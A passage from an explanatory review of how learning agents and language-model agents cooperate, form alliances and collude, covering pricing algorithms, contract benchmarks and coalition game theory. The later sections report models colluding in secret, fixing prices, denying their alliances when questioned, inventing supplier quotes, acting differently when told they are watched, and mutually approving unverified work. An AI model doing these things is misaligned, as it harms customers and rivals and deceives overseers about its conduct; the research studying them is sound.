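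To explain the result, Weis and colleagues argue that an agent that meets many kinds of opponent learns to identify which kind it faces during a game and adapt to it. An opponent can then exploit this through extortion, which means behaving so that the agent does best by cooperating while the extorter keeps the larger share. The researchers confirmed this by freezing an adaptable agent and training a new one against it, which learned to extort it. When they then let two extorters learn against each other, each pressured the other to cooperate, and both became more cooperative.

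These steps work only if agents have to find out for themselves whom they are facing. When the researchers told the agents at the start of each game who their opponent was, the agents ended up defecting against each other, just as they did without the varied opponents.

Here reciprocity came from the opponents. About half of randomly drawn strategies cooperate more after cooperation than after defection, so learners regularly met players who reciprocated their cooperation. Agents in Gifting, by contrast, trained only with each other. These games also had only two players each, so nobody could be left out of an alliance.

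### Different speeds, and a choice of partner

Selfish learners can also reach cooperation if some of them learn more slowly than others. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, describe each agent by its chance of cooperating after the other player cooperates and its chance of cooperating after the other player defects. Let r be the difference between these chances for an agent's opponent. Cooperating once more costs the agent c and brings back a benefit b with an extra probability of r, so it pays if

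$$r > \frac{c}{b}$$

For the bakeries, c/b is 10/25, or 0.4. If they play repeatedly, A gains by helping more often when its help makes B over 40 percentage points more likely to help next time.

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents with b = 1 and c = 0.5. Each agent followed the slope of its own average payoff against the whole population. When all agents learned at a rate of 0.2, they ended up always defecting and earned almost nothing. When their rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, they ended up at generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that repays cooperation and forgives about half of all defections, and earned nearly 0.5 a round, close to the maximum.

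Cooperation collapses at first in both populations. Fast learners become defectors while slow learners have barely changed. Once almost everyone defects, agents seldom encounter cooperation, so they have little reason to change how they would respond to it. Slow learners that started out reciprocal therefore stop forgiving defectors but would still return cooperation. If enough of them are left, cooperating becomes worthwhile again. Different learning rates matter mainly in this early phase. When the researchers gave everyone the same low rate after forgiveness had collapsed, the population still recovered.

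Slow learners preserve reciprocity but don't create it. Wolfe and Plotkin's population had some reciprocity at the start because they drew the initial strategies at random. Small groups have less variety of strategies to preserve, and populations of ten cooperated in only some runs. Gifting has neither favourable condition, because its group has only three agents and they all learn at the same rate.

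Partner choice also depends on variety. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) studies agents that can't remember what others did. An agent keeps its partner if both cooperated, and otherwise draws a new one at random.

Consider a game of two rounds. An agent that defects in the first round always gets a new partner, who is of average cooperativeness. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner also cooperated, and such partners are more cooperative than average. Cooperating therefore makes the next partner more likely to cooperate, by an amount equal to the variance of cooperation rates in the population. The benefit is b times this variance. Cooperating costs c in each round, so agents learn to cooperate more if

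$$b\,\mathrm{Var}(x) > 2c$$

where x is an agent's probability of cooperating. The variance is at most 1/4, which it reaches when half the agents always cooperate and half never do, so b has to be more than 8c. (Russell and colleagues state the looser condition b > 4c, but the stricter one follows from their formula.) Longer games make the condition easier to meet. If everyone cooperates equally often, the variance is zero and a new partner is no better or worse than the old one. Russell and colleagues prove that populations end in defection if partners always change or always stay.

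An agent in Gifting can stop giving chips to a partner that doesn't return them, but it has only one other player to turn to.

### Programs that keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated firms that used Q-learning to set prices simultaneously in each period. Each firm's program kept a table of its estimates of each price's value, given the prices all firms had charged in the previous period. It learned from its own profits and experimented less over time. The programs couldn't communicate and knew nothing about the market at the start.

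The programs typically settled on prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level. Three or four firms also kept prices high, though less so than two. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (October 2026), Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. With a production cost of 1, competing firms would charge about 1.47 and a monopolist about 1.93. The programs averaged about 1.78, two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

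High prices alone don't show that the programs learned reciprocity. Economists usually say firms are colluding only if they keep prices high by punishing anyone who undercuts the others. Calvano and colleagues looked for such punishment by forcing one program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival cut its own price in response, and then both gradually returned to their old prices. If this was punishment, the programs had learned to reciprocate by trial and error, without special rewards or varied opponents.

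In German towns with two competing petrol stations, margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software but not when only one did, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) puts the increase at almost a third. These figures don't show what the software had learned, or whether it used reinforcement learning.

### Punishment or incomplete learning?

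Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same response to a price cut, then tested whether it would deter such cuts. They switched off learning and calculated each program's most profitable strategy against its partner's fixed reactions. A one-period cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as expected if punishment works. But the best strategy raised profits by 17.5% on average, and in all but one of the 1,024 pairs at least one program could have gained by changing strategy. Prices stayed high because the programs hadn't found these better strategies.

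The apparent punishment also followed generous moves. When the researchers forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut its own price in 960 pairs. Those cuts could still be punishment, since a strict agreement might punish any change. But about nine in ten pairs each ended up at the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point. They would have returned there after any disturbance, so their return after a price cut is poor evidence that they were punishing it.

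The programs also failed to cooperate with programs they had not trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different training runs, average prices fell from two thirds of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13% of the way. Calvano and colleagues had also matched programs with new partners, but let them keep learning. Extra profits fell from 85% of the possible gain to about 20%, then partly recovered as the programs learned again.

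Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that incomplete learning can keep prices high. A program has to try undercutting to discover that it is profitable. If all firms happen to charge the high price throughout the experimentation period, none of them discovers this, and they keep charging it afterwards. The same can happen with the competitive price, so chance can decide which price they settle on. The paper also shows that some learned tables lead firms to punish price cuts, including through a strategy that punishes a cut forever and is stable if firms are patient enough. Theory therefore allows both incomplete learning and punishment as explanations for high prices.

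*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) still treats the punishment as real, interpreting the programs' behaviour as a simple system of rewards and punishments. It proposes a training penalty that provably removes equilibria based on threats of punishment. This penalty greatly reduced collusion in simulations, which supports the punishment explanation, although the penalty might also disrupt high prices that persist for other reasons.

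On the other side, *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) notes that programs without memory can also keep prices high, and they can't be punishing a rival for a price they don't remember. More experimentation also helps prevent incomplete learning, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learning programs don't collude if they experiment enough.

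The calculation by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso is the best evidence about the original simulations, because it considers every way a program could deviate, not just a single price cut. But the calculation doesn't rule out real collusion by better learners. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* found that more advanced algorithms sometimes reached high prices at which each was responding as well as possible to the other, and they got there much faster than Q-learning. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning can find a stable cooperative strategy called Pavlov, which repeats a move that worked and changes one that didn't. But according to Chica and colleagues, both players in the proof share one table and start with optimistic estimates, so they aren't independent learners in the sense that matters for Gifting.

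### Why high prices are easier than alliances

Even real collusion between pricing programs would be easier than an alliance in Gifting. Sellers meet again in the next period, so a firm that loses customers to a price cut can respond. In Gifting, a player who withholds its last chip may face no response, because each new game starts over.

The sellers also take their gains from customers, who follow a fixed demand formula in these simulations. Customers behave much like a stubborn player because they can't learn or offer one seller a better deal for abandoning the other. Two sellers can both earn more than they would by competing, whereas in Gifting, two partners can gain only at the expense of a third player, who is also learning and might ally with either one. The sellers don't have to choose allies, since every firm in the market takes part.

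### So Long Sucker

So Long Sucker makes alliances harder than Gifting does. Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented this four-player board game in 1950. De Carufel and Jerade (2024), in *So Long Sucker*, set out its rules. In Nash's version, each player starts with seven chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player places a chip on a pile or starts a new one, then chooses who moves next from among the players whose colour isn't in that pile. (If all the colours are in it, the turn goes to the player whose highest chip lies deepest.)

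When a chip lands on another of the same colour, the player with that colour captures the pile, discards at least one chip from it and moves next. Players can use captured chips of other colours or give them away. Anyone who has no chips when their turn comes is out unless another player donates one, and the last player left wins.

Players can make deals in front of everyone, but nothing enforces them. De Carufel and Jerade give an example in which Yellow is running out of chips and Red wants to capture a pile. Red asks Yellow to start a new pile with a blue chip and pass the turn to Red, and promises Yellow a yellow chip from the captured pile in return. Yellow has to help first, and Red could then keep the chip. An exchange of gifts has the same problem, but in this game only one player can win, so even a successful alliance has to break up. A later version of the game awards one point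 to the first player eliminated, two to the second, three to the third and four to the winner. The points always add up to 10, but two allies can both gain by outlasting the others.

Sharan and Adak (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, trained three kinds of Q-learning agent on a version of the game without negotiation. The agents averaged 102 to 108 points of reward, about half the maximum, while random play averaged −9. These scores are weak evidence about alliances because, during training, agents earned reward for legal moves, especially early ones, and lost it for illegal moves, which they still made occasionally. An agent could therefore score well by following the rules and playing quickly, without helping or betraying anyone. Language models could play the version with negotiation, since they can already bargain in Diplomacy.

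### When the claim holds

The claim that learners can't create reciprocity holds best for agents like those in Gifting. Each agent learns from its own reward and ignores how the others learn. The agents all train together at the same rate, start with little or no reciprocity, and never meet opponents that already reward cooperation. They also play a short game for a fixed prize, so a player who breaks a promise near the end can win outright before anyone responds. Every successful experiment changed at least one of these conditions.

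## Do language-model agents form alliances and keep contracts?

Agents built on language models can read a game's rules and describe a deal in words, so unlike the agents in Gifting, they don't have to find a useful contract by chance. One agent can propose an exchange in its first message, and its partner can accept, refuse or ask for more.

Agents that understand a game still face the dilemma in it, though. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four social dilemmas once each and told every model to maximise its own points. The newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, and it usually refused to contribute in a public goods game.

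### Contracts that the agents draft

Besides the three-player public goods game, the set included the Prisoner's Dilemma, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the trust game, one player can invest and the other can keep the proceeds. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets a $2 bonus and the other pays a $2 penalty, so each has reason to undercut the other until both name $2.

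Tewolde and colleagues then added one mechanism at a time:

- Under repetition, the same players meet for another round with 80% probability.
- Under reputation, players change partners every round and see what the new partner did recently. In a fuller version they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- A mediator is a program that plays for everyone who delegates to it, following a plan that the players know in advance.
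- A contract sets payments between the players that depend on their actions.

The agents had to write the contracts themselves. Each one drafted a proposal, all of them voted on the drafts, and the players then decided whether to accept the winning draft. They designed mediators the same way. The agents had more to do than under the payment contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues, where the researchers wrote the rule and the agents settled only the amount.

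In the table, 0 is the reward when everyone defects and 1 is the reward when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after simulated selection, in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, simple version | 0.32 | – |
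| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, each of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, so the differences come from how well the models used them. The models used reputation badly, cooperating less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. This gives agents no reason to build a good reputation.

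Most of the contracts were well designed. In the public goods game, 94% of them made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the other players did, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma 81% did. The trust game was harder. Its second player earns 10 by sharing the proceeds and 20 by keeping them, so a contract has to take more than 10 from a player who keeps them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's contracts made cooperation stable 83% of the time, compared with only 50% to 67% for the other models. But a group needs only one good contract, and in most of the games at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time. The players accepted the winning contract even more often.

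Weaker models had more trouble. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, a small open model, often failed to delegate to the mediator that the group had chosen. This was the main reason contracts did better than mediators when all six models were equally common. But contracts confused these two models in the Stag Hunt, where players only need to trust each other to choose the better option. All the other mechanisms solved that game for them. GPT-4o sometimes worked out which action was best and then picked one at random to "stay unpredictable".

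Contracts also moved money between the models. The version of Gemini 3 Flash that answered without reasoning first scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. A high average can therefore hide a split that is bad for one side. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

Selection raises cooperation under these mechanisms and lowers it without them. With no mechanism, the more cooperative models earn less than the others and die out. With contracts, the models that defect or agree to bad terms become less common. Because selection changes how common each model is without training any of them, the near-perfect scores in the last column come from a few capable models dealing mostly with each other. Those scores are weak evidence about a market in which some traders keep using cheap models.

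### Contracts in code and in plain language

The contracts in CoopEval cover a single round. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies longer deals, where one side often has to do its part long before the other does. In its game, CT-Bench, two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a 16-square board and head for the opposite corner. Entering a red or blue square uses up a chip of that colour. Red begins with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the neutral corners.

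Players score only if they reach the goal, earning 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over. The shortest route takes six moves. A player who pays for all six keeps 10 chips and scores 70, so the best possible total is 140.

Wyse and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and paired each model with a copy of itself. On some boards, both players can finish alone. On mutually dependent boards, each needs two chips from the other. On asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs help.

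Players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced these promises. The models broke 32% of them on average. Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen3-30B broke 94%, though a player could also fail to pay because it had run out of the right chips. A general statement about whether language models keep promises would hide most of this variation between models.

In other games, the players could also negotiate a contract before anyone moved. Wyse and colleagues compared three kinds:

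- A code-like contract lists particular squares and who will pay for whom on each. The program makes the payments automatically, and a player who can't pay when a payment falls due scores zero.
- A plain-language contract is the negotiation itself. On every turn, a separate language model rereads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers the move.
- A points contract transfers up to 20 points from one player to the other when a player reaches the goal.

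Code-like contracts raised the players' joint reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum, or from about 108 points to 125. On 45 of the 60 boards where at least one player needed help, these contracts gave the best or joint-best chance of both players finishing, compared with 6 boards for playing without a contract.

On asymmetric boards, nearly all of the contract's benefit went to Blue, the weaker player, whose average reward was 68% higher than without a contract. Red's average reward did not change significantly. The scoring helps explain why. For example, Red might be able to finish alone in six moves and score 70, while Blue needs one red chip.

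| Deal | Red's score | Blue's score |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 70 | 0 |
| Red pays for one of Blue's moves | 65 | 75 |
| Each pays for one of the other's moves | 70 | 70 |
| Red pays for one move, Blue for two | 75 | 65 |

An equal exchange saves Blue from scoring nothing but leaves Red no better or worse off than it would have been alone. Red could ask for two moves in return for one, and Blue should agree. To do so, Red would have to find a different route, through two blue squares, while still negotiating. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models missed such opportunities and settled for balanced terms. In 49% of the code-like contracts on asymmetric boards, each player paid for the same number of squares.

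The models struck much more unequal deals with points contracts, which don't require a new route. On 39% of asymmetric boards, only one player received points from the other. When Red made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it gained an average of 7.4 points from the contract. So the models could use a strong bargaining position when the terms were simple enough.

On mutually dependent boards, players did worse with plain-language contracts than with none. Both players finished in 46% of games with a plain-language contract, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a code-like one. The two kinds of contract were equally generous, each covering about 2.6 squares per game, but the two players needed four between them, so they usually had to make further deals. Players with code-like contracts proposed 3.0 such deals per game and accepted 1.4, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted by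 players with plain-language contracts.

When these players turned down a deal, they cited the contract as the reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% under code-like contracts. They seem to have believed that the agreement already covered what they needed. Gaps are probably easier to notice in a list of squares than in a long conversation, although Wyse and colleagues did not test this separately. A contract can evidently do harm even when both sides honour it, if it leads them to stop negotiating too early.

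An agent that reasons well may still lose potential allies if it explains itself badly. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) scored 11 models on their behaviour, private reasoning and messages in 24 games that mix cooperation with conflict. In the hardest games, which involve hidden roles and persuasion, the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale averaged 94 out of 100 for reasoning but 58 for communication, while GPT-5.1 scored 86 and 84. Another language model graded the reasoning and helped grade the messages, so small differences mean little.

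### When there is somebody to ally against

Neither CoopEval nor CT-Bench shows whether language models form alliances. CT-Bench has only two players. CoopEval has three in its public goods game, but cooperation in that game benefits all of them. CoopEval's theory, like the theorem of Geffner and colleagues, doesn't cover contests over a fixed prize. The models in these studies also couldn't choose between partners, and no outsider offered their partner a better deal.

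Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, directly tested alliances against outsiders in two four-player games. One was Liar's Bar, a card game in which players lay cards face down and claim that they match a target card. The next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge runs a growing risk of elimination. The other was a text version of Clean Up.

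The researchers offered one player a tool that it could share with a partner of its choice, either a private message channel or a stream of strategic hints. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. The alliance formed only if the partner also agreed. Refusing carried no penalty, but ten of the 12 models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

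GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints, but only 3% of its own offers led to an alliance because it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude always refused. Language models can thus fail when choosing a partner, as equal players can in Gifting, because they have to choose before they know who is willing.

The wording of an offer strongly affected whether models accepted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer that called the tools unfair, and it still refused when the researchers removed only that description. When they also removed the adversarial language, leaving the wording neutral, it accepted the private channel every time. Zeng and Rudzicz found the same pattern in four newer models, using 50 offers of each kind.

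| Model | Channel, "unfair" | Hints, "unfair" | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Zeng and Rudzicz count every acceptance as a failure, which is too strict for the neutral offers, because a player could reasonably see a private channel as a normal part of a bluffing game. But the results show that a model's refusal to join an alliance under one description is weak evidence of what it will do under another, and someone who wanted a model to collude would be unlikely to start by calling the plan unfair.

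The researchers ran full games with four small open models to see what allies did with the tools. In Liar's Bar, two players given a private channel used it to reveal their cards (in 80% of messages), choose whom to target (74%) and promise not to challenge each other (74%). Their challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from about 10 points a game to 32.

Nothing in the game enforced the promises not to challenge. Such promises are easier to keep because they require no action, like the promises of neutrality that language models mostly kept in Diplomacy. The partners also played a long series of games, so either could have retaliated later if the other broke its promise. Cooperation in the games with hints is weaker evidence of alliance-building because the hints instructed both partners not to challenge each other.

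Some models also hid their alliances. After the newer models accepted a neutrally worded offer, Zeng and Rudzicz asked them whether they had. Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time when the questioner could see only its public answer. Both OpenAI models sometimes denied it too, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Sonnet 5 often denied accepting fair tools as well, so its denials don't necessarily show that it saw the alliance as wrong.

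### Price-fixing between rival sellers

Sellers who agree to keep prices high form an alliance against their customers, or against a seller outside the agreement. Zeng and Rudzicz cite earlier experiments in which language models fixed prices, divided up markets and coordinated in auctions. The best-known recent examples come from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs. *Vending-Bench 2* puts a model in charge of a vending machine business for a simulated year and scores it on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

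In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 competed there under pseudonyms. According to Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15. All three were buying them at $1.50. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

A little arithmetic shows the temptation. Suppose 100 customers all buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices are equal. At $2.15, each seller makes about $21.70. A seller who charges a cent less makes $64 and leaves the others with nothing. The models had no trouble finding the agreement or putting it into words, but it collapsed at once because nothing made it costly to break. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) also reports that Sol soon undercut its own minimum.)

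Undercutting doesn't seem to have given Sol a large lead. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Sol finished that round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. These balances also depend on parts of the business other than pricing, so we can't use them to work out what the broken agreement was worth.

Language models can propose subtler arrangements than a minimum price. A forum post, *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, quotes messages between sellers in a simulated auction. OpenAI's o4-mini said it would ask for $79 and told a rival to ask for at least $80, so that o4-mini would win the sale, then offered to rotate for the next batch. Partners in Odd One Out need to take turns in a similar way. But the rival has to give up the first sale in return for only a promise, and a collection of striking messages doesn't show how often sellers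 kept such promises.

Anthropic's models have differed greatly in collusion from one release to the next. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Claude Fable 5 played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In one case it planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. That arrangement would be more durable than an agreed minimum price, since Fable 5 could cut off the competitor's supplies.

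Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, whereas its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The other two models in Opus 5.5's games, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, did not collude either. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games without a cartel.

The evidence comes from only four games, all with the same three players, and Opus 5.5 might also have joined a cartel if a rival had pressed it harder. But it considered colluding thirty times and declined each time, so it didn't abstain merely because it hadn't thought of it. These models can form cartels, and whether they do can change from one release to the next.

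### Does a test show what the models would do?

A model may refuse to collude because it suspects a test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026), reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had recognised the solo version of Vending-Bench and recalled details from the paper describing it. When a supplier went out of business, Fable 5.2 suspected a set-up. It placed only small orders, missed out on bulk prices and came twelfth.

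Zeng and Rudzicz tested the effect of observation more directly. Claude Opus 5 always accepted the private channel when the offer described the channel as unfair and didn't mention an evaluator. Its acceptance rate fell to 20% when the researchers told it that an external evaluator could inspect its decision, and to 64% when they told it that the evaluator could not. The rates varied widely across five versions of the prompt, but they suggest that some refusals depend on whether the model is told its decision could be inspected.

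Suspicion of being tested is a less convincing explanation for Opus 5.5's record in the Arena. Andon Labs caught it inventing competing quotes to mislead suppliers, and it also refused to give customers refunds. A model that behaved well because it suspected a test would presumably have avoided both. Opus 5.5 may instead have learned to treat price-fixing in particular as off limits.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

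Q-learning pricing programs largely stopped cooperating when researchers gave them new partners. Language models carry more of their earlier behaviour into new situations. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that had to check each other's work under a rule they couldn't satisfy, while their reward favoured approval. The pairs began approving work that neither had verified. Cahyono saved their histories at that point and resumed them under changed conditions, using three models, including GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

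Pairs kept approving unverified work even after Cahyono told them the reward had ended. When a new agent replaced one partner and there was no reward, the newcomer never approved unverified work, but the remaining partner still did. When the reward was in place, the newcomer and the remaining partner colluded, even if the newcomer was a different model. Erasing the agents' memories ended the collusion in every case, as did repairing the fault that had made honest checking impossible.

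The agents' record of what they had done together therefore kept them behaving the same way after the incentive had gone. An alliance in Gifting would be a much harder test of this habit, because an agent there could gain by betraying its ally, which neither of Cahyono's agents could do.

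## How stable are contracted alliances, and who loses by them?

A binding contract stops allies from cheating each other, but an outsider can still win one of them over before they sign or after the contract ends. The classic example is the three-person majority game, in which any two players can take a whole prize of 1 and divide it as they like. Von Neumann and Morgenstern explain in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* that each partner must consider that the other could leave and join the third player.

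Suppose A and B start with half each. Whoever has nothing can break up the alliance by offering one of the partners more.

| Alliance | A | B | C | Next offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | C offers A 0.6 |
| A and C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | B offers C 0.5 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A offers B 0.6 |
| A and B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | C offers A 0.5 |

No division of the prize would end the bidding. Game theorists describe this using the core, which Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, defines as the set of payoffs that no group of players can improve on by forming its own alliance. Let a, b and c be the three players' payoffs. Each pair can get 1 by itself, so a division in the core would have to satisfy

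$$a + b \ge 1, \qquad a + c \ge 1, \qquad b + c \ge 1$$

Adding these inequalities gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 3, so the payoffs would have to total at least 3/2. The prize is only 1, so the core is empty.

Forgó notes that constant-sum games in general have empty cores. This assumes that players can transfer payoffs and that alliances are worth something. In such a game, everyone except A can jointly hold A to what A could get alone, so no division in the core gives A more than that. The same applies to every other player, and these amounts add up to less than the total.

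The three bakeries have this problem too. When A and B help each other, they have 45 customers each and C has none. If C could hand over customers, it could offer A 16 of them to end the arrangement. Each bakery would go back to 30 customers, and after C handed over 16, A would have 46 and C would have 14.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern looked for a stable set, a collection of divisions that meets two conditions. First, no group both wants to switch from one division in the set to another and can enforce the switch. Second, for every division outside the set, some group prefers one inside it and can enforce it. The three equal splits between two players form such a set. Moving from A and B's alliance to A and C's benefits only C, so A has no reason to switch. Any other division leaves at least two players with less than half, and those two would do better by sharing equally.

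This gives A a reason to turn down C's offer of 0.6, since if A accepted, B could win C over and leave A with nothing. The economist Chander develops a version of stable sets for players who look ahead without limit, and proves that such sets exist in three-player games even when the core is empty. Independent learners don't look ahead in this way, so they would move towards the 0.6.

The majority game has other stable sets. In one, C always gets 0.1, while A and B can divide the remaining 0.9 in any way. C's fixed share could instead be zero or any other amount below a half. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted stable sets as a society's accepted standards of behaviour. Several standards can be possible under the same rules, so the rules may not determine who loses.

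### Are alliances in Gifting stable?

The prize in Gifting is harder to divide, because a player can only get 1, 1/2, 1/3 or nothing. If A and B have a deal to exchange chips, C can offer A the same deal, but A already expects 1/2. C can't improve the offer slightly, because one extra chip would make A the sole winner and leave C with nothing.

Therefore, no two players can both gain by breaking up an alliance. Under Serrano's definition, in which every member of the new group has to gain, all three possible alliances are in the core. The three-way draw is not in the core, because any two players can raise their shares from 1/3 to 1/2 by allying. But the alliances are only weakly stable, since if A is allied with B, A would do just as well with C.

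Lotteries remove even this weak stability. Suppose C exchanges chips with A half the time and gives A a chip for nothing the other half. In the one-chip game, with B discarding, A can expect 3/4 of the prize and C 1/4, which is better for both than A's alliance with B. The contract channel allows both kinds of deal, so C can create this lottery just by varying its offers. Lotteries let players divide the expected prize as finely as they like, so the core is empty again.

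Payments would make contracted alliances less stable. Suppose A and B have signed a binding contract to exchange their only chips, but C still has its own chip and can break the tie. A could buy C's chip for 0.2, win the whole prize and keep 0.8. B would then get nothing, so B has reason to outbid A. The price could rise until C had almost the entire prize. The contract between A and B would not prevent this unless it also banned them from dealing with C.

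Hughes and colleagues describe the agents' rewards as "chaotic" in the experiment where all three could sign contracts, and they attribute this to competition for partners. Weak stability is one possible reason, because an agent that is indifferent between two partners can switch after a small change in either one's behaviour.

The short contracts may also have encouraged switching. Each contract covers one exchange, but each player has five chips. If A trades once with B and once with C, A has two chips and the others have one each. B and C can catch up by trading with each other. A player that trades with both rivals can get ahead of them, so loyalty to one partner is not necessarily the best strategy. The reward curves alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but a record of which pairs traded in each game, and in what order, would help.

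The three rewards still average 1/3 whichever alliances form, as they did when everyone discarded. An agent that can sign contracts has a large advantage over a rival that can't, but agents gain nothing on average once all of them can.

### How the dilemma protects the outsider

An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group can agree on a change that would benefit all its members and that no member or subgroup would then want to abandon. In the one-chip game without contracts, everyone discarding is coalition-proof when C always discards. A and B would both gain by exchanging chips, but B would not give A a chip after receiving A's, so their plan isn't credible and C keeps its third.

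Greed and fear therefore hurt the potential allies, A and B, but also protect the outsider, C. A binding contract makes A and B's plan credible, so C loses that protection.

Longer contracts would strengthen the alliance. If A and B could promise each other all five chips at the start, neither could switch partners halfway through. C could compete for a partner only before A and B signed, and everyone would have reason to sign quickly to avoid being left out.

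A large enough fine has a similar effect. Suppose players can pay each other, and A has to pay F to leave B for C. A and C would then have 1 − F to share, and A would need more than the 1/2 it already expects. C can offer that much only if F is below 1/2. A fine of 1/2 also deters A from taking B's chip and keeping its own, so the fine of 1 that Hughes and colleagues used would protect a contract against both.

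A lasting alliance is worse for the outsider. When partnerships keep changing, each player can expect to be in the winning pair about two thirds of the time, but if A and B stay together for good, C loses every game.

### Who pays for an alliance?

In a constant-sum game, the allies gain exactly what the outsiders lose. In other games, outsiders can lose more than the allies gain. Gelman shows in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma* that voters who form a bloc can increase their own power while reducing the average power of the electorate. Gelman calls this an unusual dilemma because "cooperation is the selfish act that hurts the larger group".

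Real firms can also ally in ways that create value, as in a simple joint venture. Suppose bakeries A and B each spend $100 a day on a half-empty delivery van. If one shared van costs $120 a day, they save $80 a day between them. As long as their prices stay the same, nobody else loses anything.

Now suppose they are the only bakeries in town and agree to raise the price of a loaf from $2 to $3. A loaf costs $1 to make. At the old price they sold 100 loaves and made a $100 profit. At the new price they sell 80 and make $160, a gain of $60. The 80 remaining customers pay $80 more in total. The other 20 go without bread. If a loaf was worth $2.50 to each of them, they each lose the 50 cents they gained by buying at $2, or $10 in total.

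| Alliance | Allies | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of chips in Gifting | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Shared van | +$80 | $0 | +$80 |
| Agreed price | +$60 | −$90 | −$30 |

The cartel mostly transfers money from customers to sellers, but it also destroys $30 of value because the bakeries no longer make 20 loaves that people wanted. A constant-sum game leaves out this loss, so it makes cartels look less harmful than they are. It also leaves out the benefit of the shared van.

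### Agreements between rivals in law

Competition law draws roughly this distinction. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal in itself, and weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms that restrict competition, and makes them void. The article exempts some agreements that improve production or distribution, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the restrictions go no further than necessary.

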